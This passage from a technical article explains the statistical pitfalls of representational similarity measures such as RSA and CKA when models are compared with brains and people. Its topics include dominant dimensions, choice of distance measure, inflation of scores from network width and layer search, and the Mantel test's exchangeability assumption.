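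Cloos and colleagues also tested what a high score guarantees. They started with random numbers and gradually adjusted them to make them more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. As the CKA score rose, the artificial data matched the largest component of the recordings first, and matched the smaller ones only when the score was already high. In one of the experiments they drew on, monkeys watched colored moving dots and had to attend to either the color or the motion. CKA came close to its maximum of 1 while the artificial data still carried less information than the recordings about which of the two the monkey was attending to, even though this was crucial to the task.

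Counting the dimensions that carry substantial variance does not rule out this problem. A common estimate of that number is the participation ratio, which is the squared sum of the components' variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. In the example, the score of 0.91 comes from one dimension, but the participation ratio is 1/0.0802, or about 12.5, so a researcher could easily conclude that the score reflects agreement across a dozen dimensions.

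A more direct check is to remove the largest components before running RSA. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) does this when comparing language models with brain data, to test whether a few dominant axes account for the score. In the example, removing the shared dimension from both spaces would lower the expected correlation from 0.91 to 0.

### Categories have the same effect

When a set of items falls into clearly separate categories, the division between them acts like a very large dimension. In the earlier example of the dog, wolf, car and truck, suppose two systems both rank dog and wolf as the closest pair and car and truck as the next closest. The four animal-vehicle pairs rank 3, 4, 5 and 6 in one system and 6, 5, 4 and 3 in the other. The squared differences are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 120/210, or 0.43. The score is clearly positive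 even though the two systems rank the animal-vehicle pairs in opposite orders.

Larger sets don't solve this. With ten animals and ten vehicles, there are 90 pairs within a category and 100 pairs between categories. Suppose that in both systems every within-category distance is smaller than every between-category distance, but the distances are otherwise unrelated, so one system may put dog next to wolf and the other next to goldfish. The expected Spearman correlation between their distances is about 0.75. Even if one system exactly reversed the other's order within both groups of pairs, the correlation would be about 0.50.

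Two systems could therefore score 0.75 on such a set either by agreeing moderately well about everything, or by agreeing perfectly that animals differ from vehicles and not at all about finer distinctions.

### Agreement about the whole layout and about neighbors

Looking at nearby items on their own is one way to separate the two situations. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) does this with a method called Neighborhood-Weighted RSA. Like ordinary RSA with Spearman's correlation, the method ranks all the distances within each model. It then calculates the correlation between the two sets of ranks, counting each pair of items in proportion to an assigned weight. In the simplest version, a pair has a weight of 1 if either item is among the other's k nearest neighbors in either model, and 0 otherwise. As k grows, the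 calculation includes more distant pairs, until it includes every pair and gives the same result as ordinary RSA.

Nearest-neighbor overlap also measures local agreement, but it is a percentage, so researchers can't compare it directly with a correlation to tell whether two models agree more locally or globally. Neighborhood-Weighted RSA puts local and global agreement on the same scale.

Wu and Khosla illustrate the method with 20 artificial points in five classes, showing that two spaces can agree globally with almost no local agreement, or the reverse. In the first case, the two spaces have the same class centers, but the points within each class have swapped places. The global score is 0.93, while the local score, with k = 1, is −0.16. In the second case, the arrangement within each class is identical, but the classes have moved around. The local score is 1.00 for k up to 3, and the global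 score is only 0.14.

They then applied the method to 16 language models, ranging from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using 10,000 sentences from each of two collections of web text. The global correlation between pairs of models was about 0.53. When each sentence's neighborhood contained only the closest 0.5% of the sentences, or 50 of them, the correlation was about 0.10. It rose steadily as the neighborhoods grew, but even at 20% it had reached only about 0.31. So the models agreed much better about which sentences are far apart than about which of two nearby sentences is closer. (These are comparisons between models. They don't show how well any of the models agrees with people.)

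Some of this gap may come from how the method selects pairs. It includes a pair if the items are close in either model, so it keeps pairs that are close in one model and far apart in the other but excludes pairs that are far apart in both. This tends to lower a correlation even when two models agree equally well at every scale. Wu and Khosla point out that the method doesn't force the local score to be lower, since it was higher in one of their artificial cases. They also found the same pattern when they used weights that fall off gradually with distance. Neither point shows how much of the drop from 0.53 to 0.10 is due to the selection, so the figures are better evidence that local agreement is weak than of its exact level.

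They also built groups of 50 sentences that share a feature, such as their meaning, and ran ordinary RSA within each group. Among 50 different wordings of the same statement, scores averaged 0.50, compared with 0.48 across sentences from different groups. If the models agreed only about broad topics, scores within these groups should have been much lower. Scores did fall to 0.33 among sentences that had the same grammatical form but different words and meanings. The models evidently share some fine distinctions too, so a low score among nearest neighbors doesn't mean that all detail is specific to each model.

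A different approach is to reshape the distances before comparing them. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (Lin, 2023) develops a method that sets every distance below a lower threshold to 0 and every distance above an upper threshold to 1. The argument for the upper threshold is that once two items are far enough from each other, a system can already tell them apart almost perfectly, so more distance makes little practical difference. Ordinary RSA counts such differences in full. For example, its score can depend on whether a dog is slightly farther from a truck than from a bus, although nobody is likely to confuse a dog with either.

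### Simple features take up more of the variance

So far, we have assumed the size of each dimension. In a trained network, that size depends on what the network learned and how it learned it. There is good evidence that size is a poor guide to how much the network relies on a feature.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks to report both an easy feature and a hard one. The internal geometry of these networks was very similar to that of networks trained on the easy feature alone. Networks trained on easy features also resembled each other more across training runs than networks trained on hard features did.

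Later experiments measured how strongly a network represents each feature. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, a small network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to answer two yes-or-no questions about them. The easy question was whether one particular input was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which can't be determined from any one of them. The trained network answered both perfectly on inputs it had not seen before.

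However, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for only about 5%. By the squared-variance rule, the easy feature would count roughly a hundred times as much in a comparison of distances. Yet the network needed both features equally, since it had to answer both questions. The researchers confirmed this by shifting the activations along the direction that represents the hard feature, which flipped the network's answer to the hard question without changing its answer to the easy one. This took a smaller shift than the easy feature required, because the hard feature accounts for so little of the variance.

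In RSA, two networks that both compute hard features of the odd-or-even type can therefore look less similar to each other than each looks to a network that only computes easy features. Lampinen and colleagues found the same thing when they trained networks on several features at once. Networks trained on several hard tasks looked more like networks that solved easier tasks with the same inputs than like other networks trained on exactly the same hard tasks. A researcher who used RSA to identify networks that do the same thing would have grouped them wrongly. Results were similar when cosine distance was used instead of Euclidean distance.

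The order of learning is part of the explanation. Networks learn easy features early, and an easy feature's variance keeps growing long after the network has learned it. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance between the two features but didn't close it.

The rest of the explanation is that a hard feature can be computed in more than one way. To tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, a network can check that at least one is on and that they are not both on, or it can check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". These methods always give the same answer, but they produce different intermediate activations and therefore different distances. When the researchers counted every pattern in the relevant inputs as part of the hard feature, and also trained that feature first, the gap disappeared. These internal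 differences somewhat soften the criticism of RSA, because a low score isn't simply wrong about two networks that reach the same answer by different steps, though it doesn't show that they compute different features.

Other factors besides complexity also affect how much variance a feature takes up. Features present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, features that the model had to output earlier generally took up more. The bias toward simple features also has exceptions. ResNets, a type of image network, represented an object's shape more strongly than its color, although color was easier to learn. In some small networks, a particular combination of training methods even produced a slight bias toward the hard feature. The largest dimension therefore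 may not be the simplest one, and its size may have little to do with its importance.

### A handful of dimensions in comparisons with the brain

There is direct evidence that a few dimensions also carry the published scores in comparisons of image networks with the human visual system. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) looked for dimensions that many networks share, and used brain scans of eight people who had all seen the same 872 photographs. They then reduced each network to the 10 dimensions it shared most with other networks, or even to 5, and repeated the RSA. The scores hardly fell, and they rose slightly for all three sets of trained networks, which differed in their starting weights, architectures or tasks.

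A similar experiment compared people with each other. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that the RSA correlation between two people's visual areas stays nearly identical after one person's data is reduced to its 10 largest components. The discarded components weren't just noise. When the researchers aligned two brains' dimensions and measured agreement on each range of them separately, they found reliable agreement across roughly the first hundred. Dimensions beyond the first ten had almost no effect on the RSA score, so a researcher who sees only that score can't tell whether two representations agree or disagree in their finer detail.

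The same weakness affects studies that use RSA to test whether a system encodes one particular property, such as real-world size. The researcher builds a matrix in which items of similar size are close together and correlates it with the system's full similarity matrix. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, simulated this test on data with known properties built in. RSA often missed the properties that contributed little variance. Their alternative method breaks the similarity matrix into separate dimensions and tests the property against the one that fits it best. It detected the same properties under considerably more noise. A non-significant RSA correlation is therefore weak evidence that a subtle property is absent.

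Lampinen and colleagues explain why giving every dimension the same weight would replace one bias with another. Many of the small dimensions in a network are noise. In their network with two yes-or-no outputs, at most two dimensions of the last layer can affect the answers, so with equal weights the irrelevant dimensions would dominate the comparison. They expect changing the similarity measure to help only to a limited extent, and they put more hope in studying everything a system does and which representations cause it.

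### Dominant dimensions as shared concepts

Defenders of RSA can reply that a high score is still meaningful when one or two dimensions produce most of it. A dimension that accounts for most of the variation among items may well be the most important thing about them, so it makes sense for RSA to give it the most weight. For a varied set of objects, that dimension might be whether they are living. For emotion words, it might be valence (how pleasant an emotion is) or arousal (how intense it is). A model that organized its concepts along the same main dimensions as people would have learned something significant about the world.

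Chen and Bonner's results support this reply. They found that the 100 dimensions of a late layer that their networks shared most widely grouped photographs by meaning, with clusters for people, animals, food and sports. Distances along these dimensions had a correlation of 0.37 with distances between written descriptions of the same photographs. The correlation was 0.00 for the 100 least shared dimensions. It was 0.05 for the shared dimensions of untrained networks, so the grouping by meaning came from training. Lampinen and colleagues similarly concede that, in their own experiments, a network that computes an easy and a hard feature looks like one that computes only the easy feature because the two networks really do have a computation in common.

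The reply establishes agreement only on the dominant dimensions, because the score would have been almost the same without agreement on the others. Even for the dominant dimensions, the earlier problem of stand-ins remains, since two different features can divide the items in the same way.

Agreement on the dominant dimensions supports the claim that a model and people both separate animals from vehicles, but not that they share the concepts of a dog and a wolf, because the difference between dogs and wolves hardly affects the score.

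## How distance measures, network width and layer choice change the score

How much a dimension counts in RSA depends on the network and on how the researcher chooses to measure distance. Researchers also choose whether to adjust the distances to fit human judgments and which layers to compare. Any of these choices can raise or lower the score, and some can change which of two models appears more like people.

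### Four ways to measure distance

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two activation vectors, ‖x − y‖. Cosine distance ignores the lengths of the vectors and depends only on the angle between them. Correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between the entries of the two vectors. It is the same as cosine distance if the researcher first subtracts from each vector the average of its own entries. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for measurement noise, and its square is

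(x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. A difference along a noisy direction counts for less than an equally large difference along a reliable one.

Suppose a layer has two units, and three items have the activations A = (1, 0), B = (10, 0) and C = (1, 1). For the Mahalanobis distances in the table, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 in the first unit and 0.1 in the second.

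| Pair | Euclidean | Cosine | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A–C | 1 | 0.29 | 10 |
| B–C | 9.06 | 0.29 | 10.04 |

C is the nearest item to A by Euclidean distance. B is the nearest by cosine distance, because A and B point in the same direction. B is also the nearest by Mahalanobis distance, which scales differences by the noise in each unit. The gap of 9 between A and B is less than one standard deviation of the noise in the unit where they differ, while the gap of 1 between A and C is ten times the noise in the unit where those two differ.

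Correlation distance is undefined for C because C has the same activation in both units, so subtracting its average leaves (0, 0), which has no direction. Exact ties like this hardly ever happen in a layer with thousands of units. But correlation distance also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns C into (1.41, 0), and its correlation with the other items can now be calculated. The same rotation leaves the Euclidean and cosine distances unchanged.

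The right measure depends on the question. If a larger activation means that an item has more of some property, B differs a lot from A, and cosine distance hides this. If length only reflects something irrelevant to the question, such as how often a word appeared in the training text, cosine distance is useful because it ignores length.

### What subtracting an average does

Researchers often subtract averages from activations before measuring distances, and two ways of doing this are easy to confuse. Correlation distance subtracts each item's average across units, while the centering step in CKA subtracts each unit's average across items.

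Centering does not change Euclidean distances, because it moves every item by the same amount, but it can greatly change cosine distances. In the example, the average of the three items is (4, 0.33). Subtracting it raises the cosine distance between A and B from 0 to 1.99, close to the maximum of 2, and lowers the distance between A and C from 0.29 to 0.05, so A's nearest item changes from B to C. Centered cosine distances also depend on which items are in the set, since adding an item can change the average.

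Subtracting each item's average across units has a justification in brain imaging. A voxel pools the activity of tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte, in *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, show that this pooling exaggerates differences in overall activity, because those differences survive it while differences in which neurons are active partly cancel out. If every voxel pools a random set of neurons, subtracting each item's average restores the original geometry, apart from chance variation. They argue that this is why correlation distance has worked so well in brain imaging, for example in revealing a close match between human brain scans and recordings from single neurons in monkeys.

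This justification doesn't apply to an artificial network, because researchers can read every unit directly. Even for brain scans, correlation distance has a drawback, since it also rescales every pattern to the same variance. Two objects that barely activate a brain area produce patterns that are mostly noise, so their correlation is close to 0 and their distance is close to 1. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte therefore prefer to subtract the average and then use Euclidean or Mahalanobis distance without rescaling each pattern's variance.

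In many language models, a few coordinates have much larger activations than all the others and dominate cosine similarity. Suppose that dog is (100, 1, 0), wolf is (20, 1, 0) and truck is (100, 0, 1). On the two small coordinates, dog and wolf are identical, and truck is different from both. But the cosine distance from dog to truck is only 0.0001, compared with 0.0008 from dog to wolf, so truck is the nearest neighbor of dog. All the cosine distances are also tiny, so a researcher might conclude that the model hardly distinguishes the three concepts. Euclidean distance also places dog closer to truck than to wolf, at 1.4 compared with 80.

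A common remedy is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its average across items and dividing by its standard deviation. In this example, standardizing makes wolf the nearest neighbor of dog again, by both measures. But like giving all dimensions equal weight, it also magnifies coordinates that carry only noise. Whether standardizing helps depends on what the large coordinates do in the model, which can't be inferred from the distances.

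### Noise and the choice of correlation

Noise makes estimated distances too large on average. Even if a brain area responds identically to two objects, the measured patterns will differ a little, so the estimated distance will be above zero. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, show that an estimated squared distance exceeds the true one, on average, by the noise variance of the difference between the two patterns divided by the number of repeated measurements. This bias has no effect on a Pearson or rank correlation if it is the same for every pair of objects, but if it varies between pairs, it can look like real structure.

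One test used simulated brain data with four conditions and no signal. The noise was slightly correlated (0.15) between consecutive conditions. One model grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the other grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Neither model was right, so each should have won about half the time. But with ordinary distances, the model that grouped neighboring conditions won 76.8% of the simulations.

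Cross-validated distances solve this problem. The researcher multiplies the difference between two patterns in one set of measurements by the difference between them in an independent set, instead of squaring a single difference. The noise in the two sets is unrelated, so it averages out to zero. With these distances, each model in the simulation won 50% of the time. Cross-validated distances are more variable, especially with only two sets of measurements, but the extra variability shrinks as the number of sets grows.

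The bias matters for brain scans and other noisy measurements of people, but usually not for the network's own distances, because a network normally produces the same activations every time it processes the same input.

The kind of distance also affects which correlation suits a comparison of the two matrices. Cosine similarity between two lists of distances treats zero as meaningful, while Pearson's correlation doesn't. For example, the lists (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) have a Pearson correlation of 1 but a cosine similarity of only 0.95. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend cosine similarity for cross-validated distances, where zero means that two patterns are the same apart from noise. For ordinary distances they recommend Pearson's correlation, provided that the bias is the same for all pairs. If a model predicts only the order of the distances, a rank correlation is enough.

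A model that contains only the categories "animal" and "vehicle" gives every animal-vehicle pair the same distance, and Spearman's correlation tends to be higher for models with many such ties. When models have many ties, Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend a version of Kendall's correlation called τ-a, which doesn't give them this advantage.

Distances in a matrix also aren't independent. The distances from dog to wolf and from dog to car both depend on the same measurement of dog, so an error in that measurement affects both. Diedrichsen and colleagues correct for these shared errors before taking the cosine similarity. They prove that, for ordinary distances, the corrected score is identical to linear CKA. RSA and CKA are therefore closely related, although CKA has a problem with wide networks that basic RSA avoids.

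### When the measure changes the answer

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, tested RSA in simulations where they knew the right answer. They gave each of 200 imaginary items 20 features and used those features to produce one response per item. They then made a rival set by replacing five of the 20 features. The task was to tell which set had produced the responses.

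In one version, the responses came from the items' correlation distances, which the researchers passed through an S-shaped function before adding noise. Ordinary regression, which predicts the responses directly from the features, picked the right set in 95.9% of 1,000 runs. RSA with correlation distance did better, at 99.0%, but RSA with Euclidean distance did much worse, at 83.4%. So whether RSA beats regression depended entirely on the distance measure. (Correlation distance had an obvious advantage here, since the researchers had used it to generate the responses.)

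Results on real data showed the opposite pattern. Gao and colleagues used the average time people need to decide whether each of 4,026 English words is a real word. They compared how well nine measures of a word's frequency and nine ratings of its emotional content predicted these times. Earlier research had found that frequency is a strong predictor, and all the methods agreed on the full set of words. But the RSA scores were 0.316 for frequency and 0.016 for emotion with Euclidean distance, and only 0.071 and 0.029 with correlation distance.

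In random samples of 50 words, a size closer to that of many experiments, Euclidean distance favored frequency 98.2% of the time and correlation distance only 72.8%. This is probably because common words score high on all nine frequency measures and rare words score low. Correlation distance subtracts each word's average score, which removes the most important difference between common and rare words.

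Preprocessing mattered almost as much. When Gao and colleagues rotated the features into their principal components, the figure for correlation distance rose from 72.8% to 99.0%, although rotation adds no information. When they also rescaled the components to equal variance, the figure for Euclidean distance fell from 98.2% to 86.8%. In one simulation, this rescaling brought Euclidean RSA close to chance.

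Gao and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every situation. Researchers who compare a model with people should therefore have a reason for their distance measure, choose it before they see the scores, and report the results for other reasonable measures. High scores by Euclidean distance, by cosine distance and after standardizing are much better evidence that a model is humanlike than a high score on only one of them.

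### Distances fitted to human judgments

Some researchers go further and let the data choose the distance measure. They look for a matrix W that transforms a network's activations so that the new distances predict people's judgments as well as possible. If W is diagonal, it only makes some units count more than others. A full matrix can also mix units together. The resulting similarities between items are

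S = XWWᵀXᵀ

where each row of X is the network's activation vector for one item.

Fitting works well. A network may encode the same features as people but in different proportions, and a good W can correct the proportions. But the same flexibility can make very different networks look equally humanlike. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, the most thorough test of this problem, found that the usual procedure often picks the wrong network.

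The researchers fitted a full matrix W for each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million odd-one-out judgments from the THINGS dataset. Several models then predicted people's choices almost as well as other people's choices do, and no model was significantly better than all the others. Next, they used one fitted model to produce artificial judgments, adding enough randomness to match the disagreement among people. They fitted all 20 models to these judgments from scratch and checked which model predicted new ones best. They repeated this with each model as the source, and with 30 random samples for each amount of data.

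With a few thousand judgments, the procedure found the right model less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With 100,000 judgments, which is typical of smaller experiments, it succeeded less than 50% of the time. Its success rate leveled off below 80%, or at around 70% when the researchers added ten more models.

The errors were systematic. A version of OpenAI's CLIP was repeatedly the best match for data that other networks had produced. Four of the 20 networks ranked worse than second, on average, at predicting their own artificial judgments. These failures were more common for networks whose geometry had to change a lot to fit people's judgments. Reducing every network to 500 dimensions didn't help, so the failures weren't explained by the extra units in larger networks, which add more numbers to adjust in W.

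Gao and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated brain data. When noise was low, learning the weights raised the correct model's score from 0.37 to 0.62 and the wrong model's from 0.33 to 0.59, so the gap between them didn't grow.

The original distances make models easier to tell apart but predict human choices less well. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* describes this as a trade-off and suggests testing items on which the candidate models disagree. It also points out that real studies are harder than the simulations, because the true source of human judgments is never among the candidates. A high fitted score shows that a humanlike geometry can be extracted from a network, but not that the network's own geometry is humanlike or that the network uses the features W emphasizes.

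### Why wide networks look similar by chance

The problems above come from how researchers calculate distances. Network size can also raise a score, even when two networks have nothing in common.

Linear CKA compares matrices of dot products between items, including each item's dot product with itself. If two networks with 1,000 units each produce only random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, an item's dot product with itself will be about 1,000, while the dot product of two different items will typically be only about 32 above or below zero. Both matrices therefore have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else, so they match fairly well. Adding units raises the chance score by making the diagonal stand out more, and adding items lowers it by increasing the share of entries off the diagonal, so the chance score depends on the ratio of units to items.

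Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyze this effect. They consider two unrelated representations with dₓ and d_y dimensions, where the dimensions are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. For n items, the squared covariances between the two sets of dimensions add up to dₓd_y / (n − 1) on average, and not to 0. If both representations have d dimensions, the resulting CKA score is roughly

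d / (n + d)

With 1,000 items, this gives a chance score of 0.09 for 100 dimensions, 0.5 for 1,000 and 0.8 for 4,000. In real networks the dimensions are correlated, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller than the number of units, which lowers the chance score.

The inflation also occurs when two networks are related. If their true CKA, measured with unlimited items, is 0.25, the same kind of calculation gives an expected score of about 0.63 when there are as many dimensions as items. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the number of items stays fixed while the number of dimensions grows, the score approaches 1 whatever the true value is.

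This is a serious concern for comparisons with people, because human studies often use few items. With 128 concepts, a layer of 4,096 units and an unrelated human space of 30 dimensions, CKA would be about 0.43 by chance if all dimensions were uncorrelated and had equal variance.

Network width affects other scores less. For k nearest neighbors among n items, the expected overlap between unrelated networks is k / (n − 1) regardless of width, or about 1% for 10 neighbors among 1,024 items. Gröger and colleagues found that the chance level of basic RSA stays close to zero as networks get wider. RSA leaves out the diagonal of the distance matrix and measures only how the other distances vary around their average.

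### Choosing the best layer

Researchers usually don't know in advance which layers will match, so they often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and networks with 32 and 40 layers give 1,280.

The highest score across many layers tends to be high even if no layer is related to the human concept space. If 20 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of passing a threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Neighboring layers are similar, so a 40-layer network doesn't provide 40 independent chances, but deeper networks still provide more than shallow ones. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so their width and number of layers can both raise their scores, regardless of how they represent the world.

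Searching a network's layers and reporting the one that best matches human judgments can inflate any score, including basic RSA. One way to avoid this is to choose the layer with one set of items and calculate the score with another.

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that handles width and layer search together:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the items in one of the networks, using the same shuffle for all of its layers. Calculate all the scores again and keep the highest.
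3. Repeat the shuffling at least 200 times, and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the results exceed (including the real one).
4. If the real score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ). Otherwise it is 0.

Calibration leaves a perfect score at 1 and changes a score that chance could easily produce to 0. Suppose a large model has a raw score of 0.70 and a chance threshold of 0.60, while a small model has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.27, so the small model scores slightly higher.

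Shuffling before taking the maximum is important because when Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the highest result, deeper networks still had an advantage. With the full procedure, unrelated random data passed the threshold no more than 5% of the time, as intended. For CKA, its results closely matched those of an existing mathematical correction for width. The procedure assumes that the items are exchangeable, but related concepts usually aren't.

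### Testing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as AI models grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. An important part of the evidence was that language models became more similar to vision models as they became more capable, even though one kind learns from text and the other from images.

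But more capable models are usually wider and deeper. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with their correction. They used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, giving the images to vision models from five families and the captions to language models from three families, for a total of 204 model pairs. For each measure, they took the highest score across layers and calculated its correlation with the language model's capability.

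| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a curved (Gaussian) kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA ignores each item's dot product with itself, which should remove most of the inflation from width. Its trend still fell from 0.65 to about zero, which suggests that layer search also caused much of the trend.

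Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent global convergence largely disappears, while convergence among neighbors remains. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. Models increasingly agree about which items are close to each other, but not about exactly how close. With a version of CKA that is sensitive to exact distances between very close items, the raw scores were near 1, but the calibrated scores for most pairs of models were indistinguishable from chance.

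After the correction, all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both global and local measures, so the correction didn't show that the models are unrelated. The correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is weaker than 0.86 but still positive.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend. After each shuffle, the procedure takes the highest score over all layers. A single pair of layers with a high chance score can therefore set the threshold for the whole network, even if the best real match is in a different pair. Chance scores grow with the effective number of dimensions, so the correction can penalize larger models.

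In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from properties of the individual models, without looking at how well they matched. When they prepared the activations as in the original study and compared fixed layers in the middle or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

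Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question the local result instead. With only 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbors of a picture of a car may not be very similar to it, because the set contains nothing closer. Two models can agree on the neighbors because there are few alternatives. With millions of images, a vision model might pick cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks captions about the same model of car.

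For one vision model and one language model, the overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbors in the two models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data didn't show this drop. The link between overlap and the strength of the language model also became much weaker with a million items. When Koepke and colleagues instead defined each neighborhood as the closest 1% of items, the overlap between images and text stayed stable.

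Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are about 1% of the set. So the agreement that remained after calibration is more local than what CKA measures, but it still concerns fairly broad kinds of things and doesn't show that the models make the same fine distinctions.

### Trends and levels

In their calibrated results, Gröger and colleagues found convergence among close neighbors and little of it in the overall arrangement. At first sight, this seems to contradict Wu and Khosla, who found that language models agree much better about the overall arrangement of sentences than about close neighbors.

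The two findings answer different questions, as Wu and Khosla point out. They measured the level of agreement, comparing large and small scales within the same pairs of models. Gröger and colleagues measured a trend, asking whether agreement rises as models become more capable. Suppose that global agreement is 0.50 for small models and 0.50 for large ones, while local agreement rises from 0.05 to 0.15. Global agreement is higher throughout, but only local agreement is increasing. (The two studies also tested different things, since one compared language models with each other and the other compared them with vision models.)

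A study that reports that larger language models are more similar to people needs to rule out network width and the search across layers as explanations. Even if the trend is real, the largest model may agree with people only about broad categories.

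## What ecologists found about the Mantel test and spatial autocorrelation

RSA researchers check a correlation against chance with a label permutation test that is older than RSA. Ecologists call it the Mantel test, and since the early 1990s they have repeatedly found that it can fail when the items are related to each other. Nearby places tend to have similar climates and soils, and organisms with similar genes. This is called spatial autocorrelation. When two unrelated variables both have it, the Mantel test often gives a significant result.

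### From disease clusters to genes

In 1967 the biostatistician Nathan Mantel wanted to know whether cancer cases cluster in space and time. If a disease is contagious, or if people in one place are briefly exposed to its cause, cases near each other should also occur at about the same time. Mantel calculated the distance and the time interval between every pair of cases, and tested whether pairs that were close in space also tended to be close in time.

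Mantel concluded that the method was general, because it could compare any two tables of distances between the same items. The biologist Robert Sokal repeated this point in 1979, and the test became very popular in ecology and genetics. Researchers in those fields most often use it to test for isolation by distance, the pattern in which populations living farther apart are more genetically different.

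Biologists also compare genetic distances with "cost distances", which estimate how hard it is for an animal to travel between two places across mountains, rivers and roads. Each cost distance describes a pair of places, so a method that needs one value per place can't use it directly. The Mantel test can, and it also combines many variables into a single number and doesn't seem to require assumptions about their distributions.

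### The procedure and its null hypothesis

The test has five steps:

1. Calculate the distance between every pair of items i and j on each variable, which gives two matrices, Dˣ and Dʸ.
2. Multiply the matching entries and add up the products: Z = Σ Dˣᵢⱼ Dʸᵢⱼ.
3. Shuffle the items in one matrix, moving each item's row and column together, and calculate Z again.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, for example 999.
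5. Count the shuffles in which Z is at least as large as the real value, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the p-value.

Many researchers use the Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances instead of Z. This gives the same p-value, because shuffling doesn't change the average or the variance of the distances, so the correlation rises and falls with Z.

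Shuffling the items rather than the individual distances is important because the distances aren't independent. With fifty items, moving one changes 49 of the 1,225 distances. Shuffling the distances individually could also produce impossible arrangements, in which A is very close to B and B to C, but A is far from C.

The meaning of a significant Mantel test is less clear. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, point out that neither Mantel nor Sokal stated the null hypothesis explicitly. Legendre, Fortin and Borcard (2015), in *Should the Mantel test be used in spatial analysis?*, say the null hypothesis is that the values in the two distance matrices are unrelated. But biologists usually want to know whether the variables behind the matrices are independent, which is a different question.

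In a hypothetical example, five villages are spaced evenly along a mountain road. The temperature falls by 1 degree from each village to the next because the road climbs, and the share of people with a certain gene variant rises by 2 percentage points because of an old migration. The two trends are unrelated. But villages one step apart differ by 1 degree and 2 points, villages two steps apart differ by 2 degrees and 4 points, and so on, so the correlation between the two distance matrices is exactly 1. Five villages can be put in 120 orders, and only the original order and its reverse give a correlation this high. The Mantel test's p-value is therefore 2/120, or about 0.017.

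The test correctly rejects the null hypothesis that the two sets of distances are unrelated, because both grow with separation along the road. But if the null hypothesis is that temperature and genes are independent, the result is a false positive. Any two steady trends along the road would produce the same result, whether they ran in the same or opposite directions.

### What exchangeability requires

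The Mantel test relies on exchangeability when it is used to test whether two variables are independent. The values of a variable are exchangeable if shuffling them among the items leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged, so that every assignment of the same values to the items was equally likely to occur.

Values drawn independently from the same distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable values don't have to be independent. If someone measures ten similar cups of tea with a thermometer that reads too high by an unknown amount, all ten readings share the same error, so they are correlated. But every pair is correlated to the same degree, so no order of the readings is more probable than any other.

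Temperatures along the mountain road are not exchangeable. A sequence such as 15, 14, 13, 12, 11 is much more likely than 13, 15, 11, 14, 12, even though both contain the same numbers.

If the values are exchangeable and the two variables are independent, the real dataset is one more random shuffle. Together with 999 artificial shuffles it gives 1,000 values of Z, and the real value is equally likely to have any rank among them. It will therefore be among the top 50 in 5% of cases, which is the false positive rate the researcher chose. Without exchangeability, the real value can rank in the top 50 more often than that, even when the variables are independent. This happens in the mountain road example because nearly every shuffle destroys the steady trend.

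The test keeps its 5% rate as long as at least one of the two variables is exchangeable. It does not matter which one the researcher shuffles, because shuffling the temperatures gives the same set of possible pairings as shuffling the gene frequencies.

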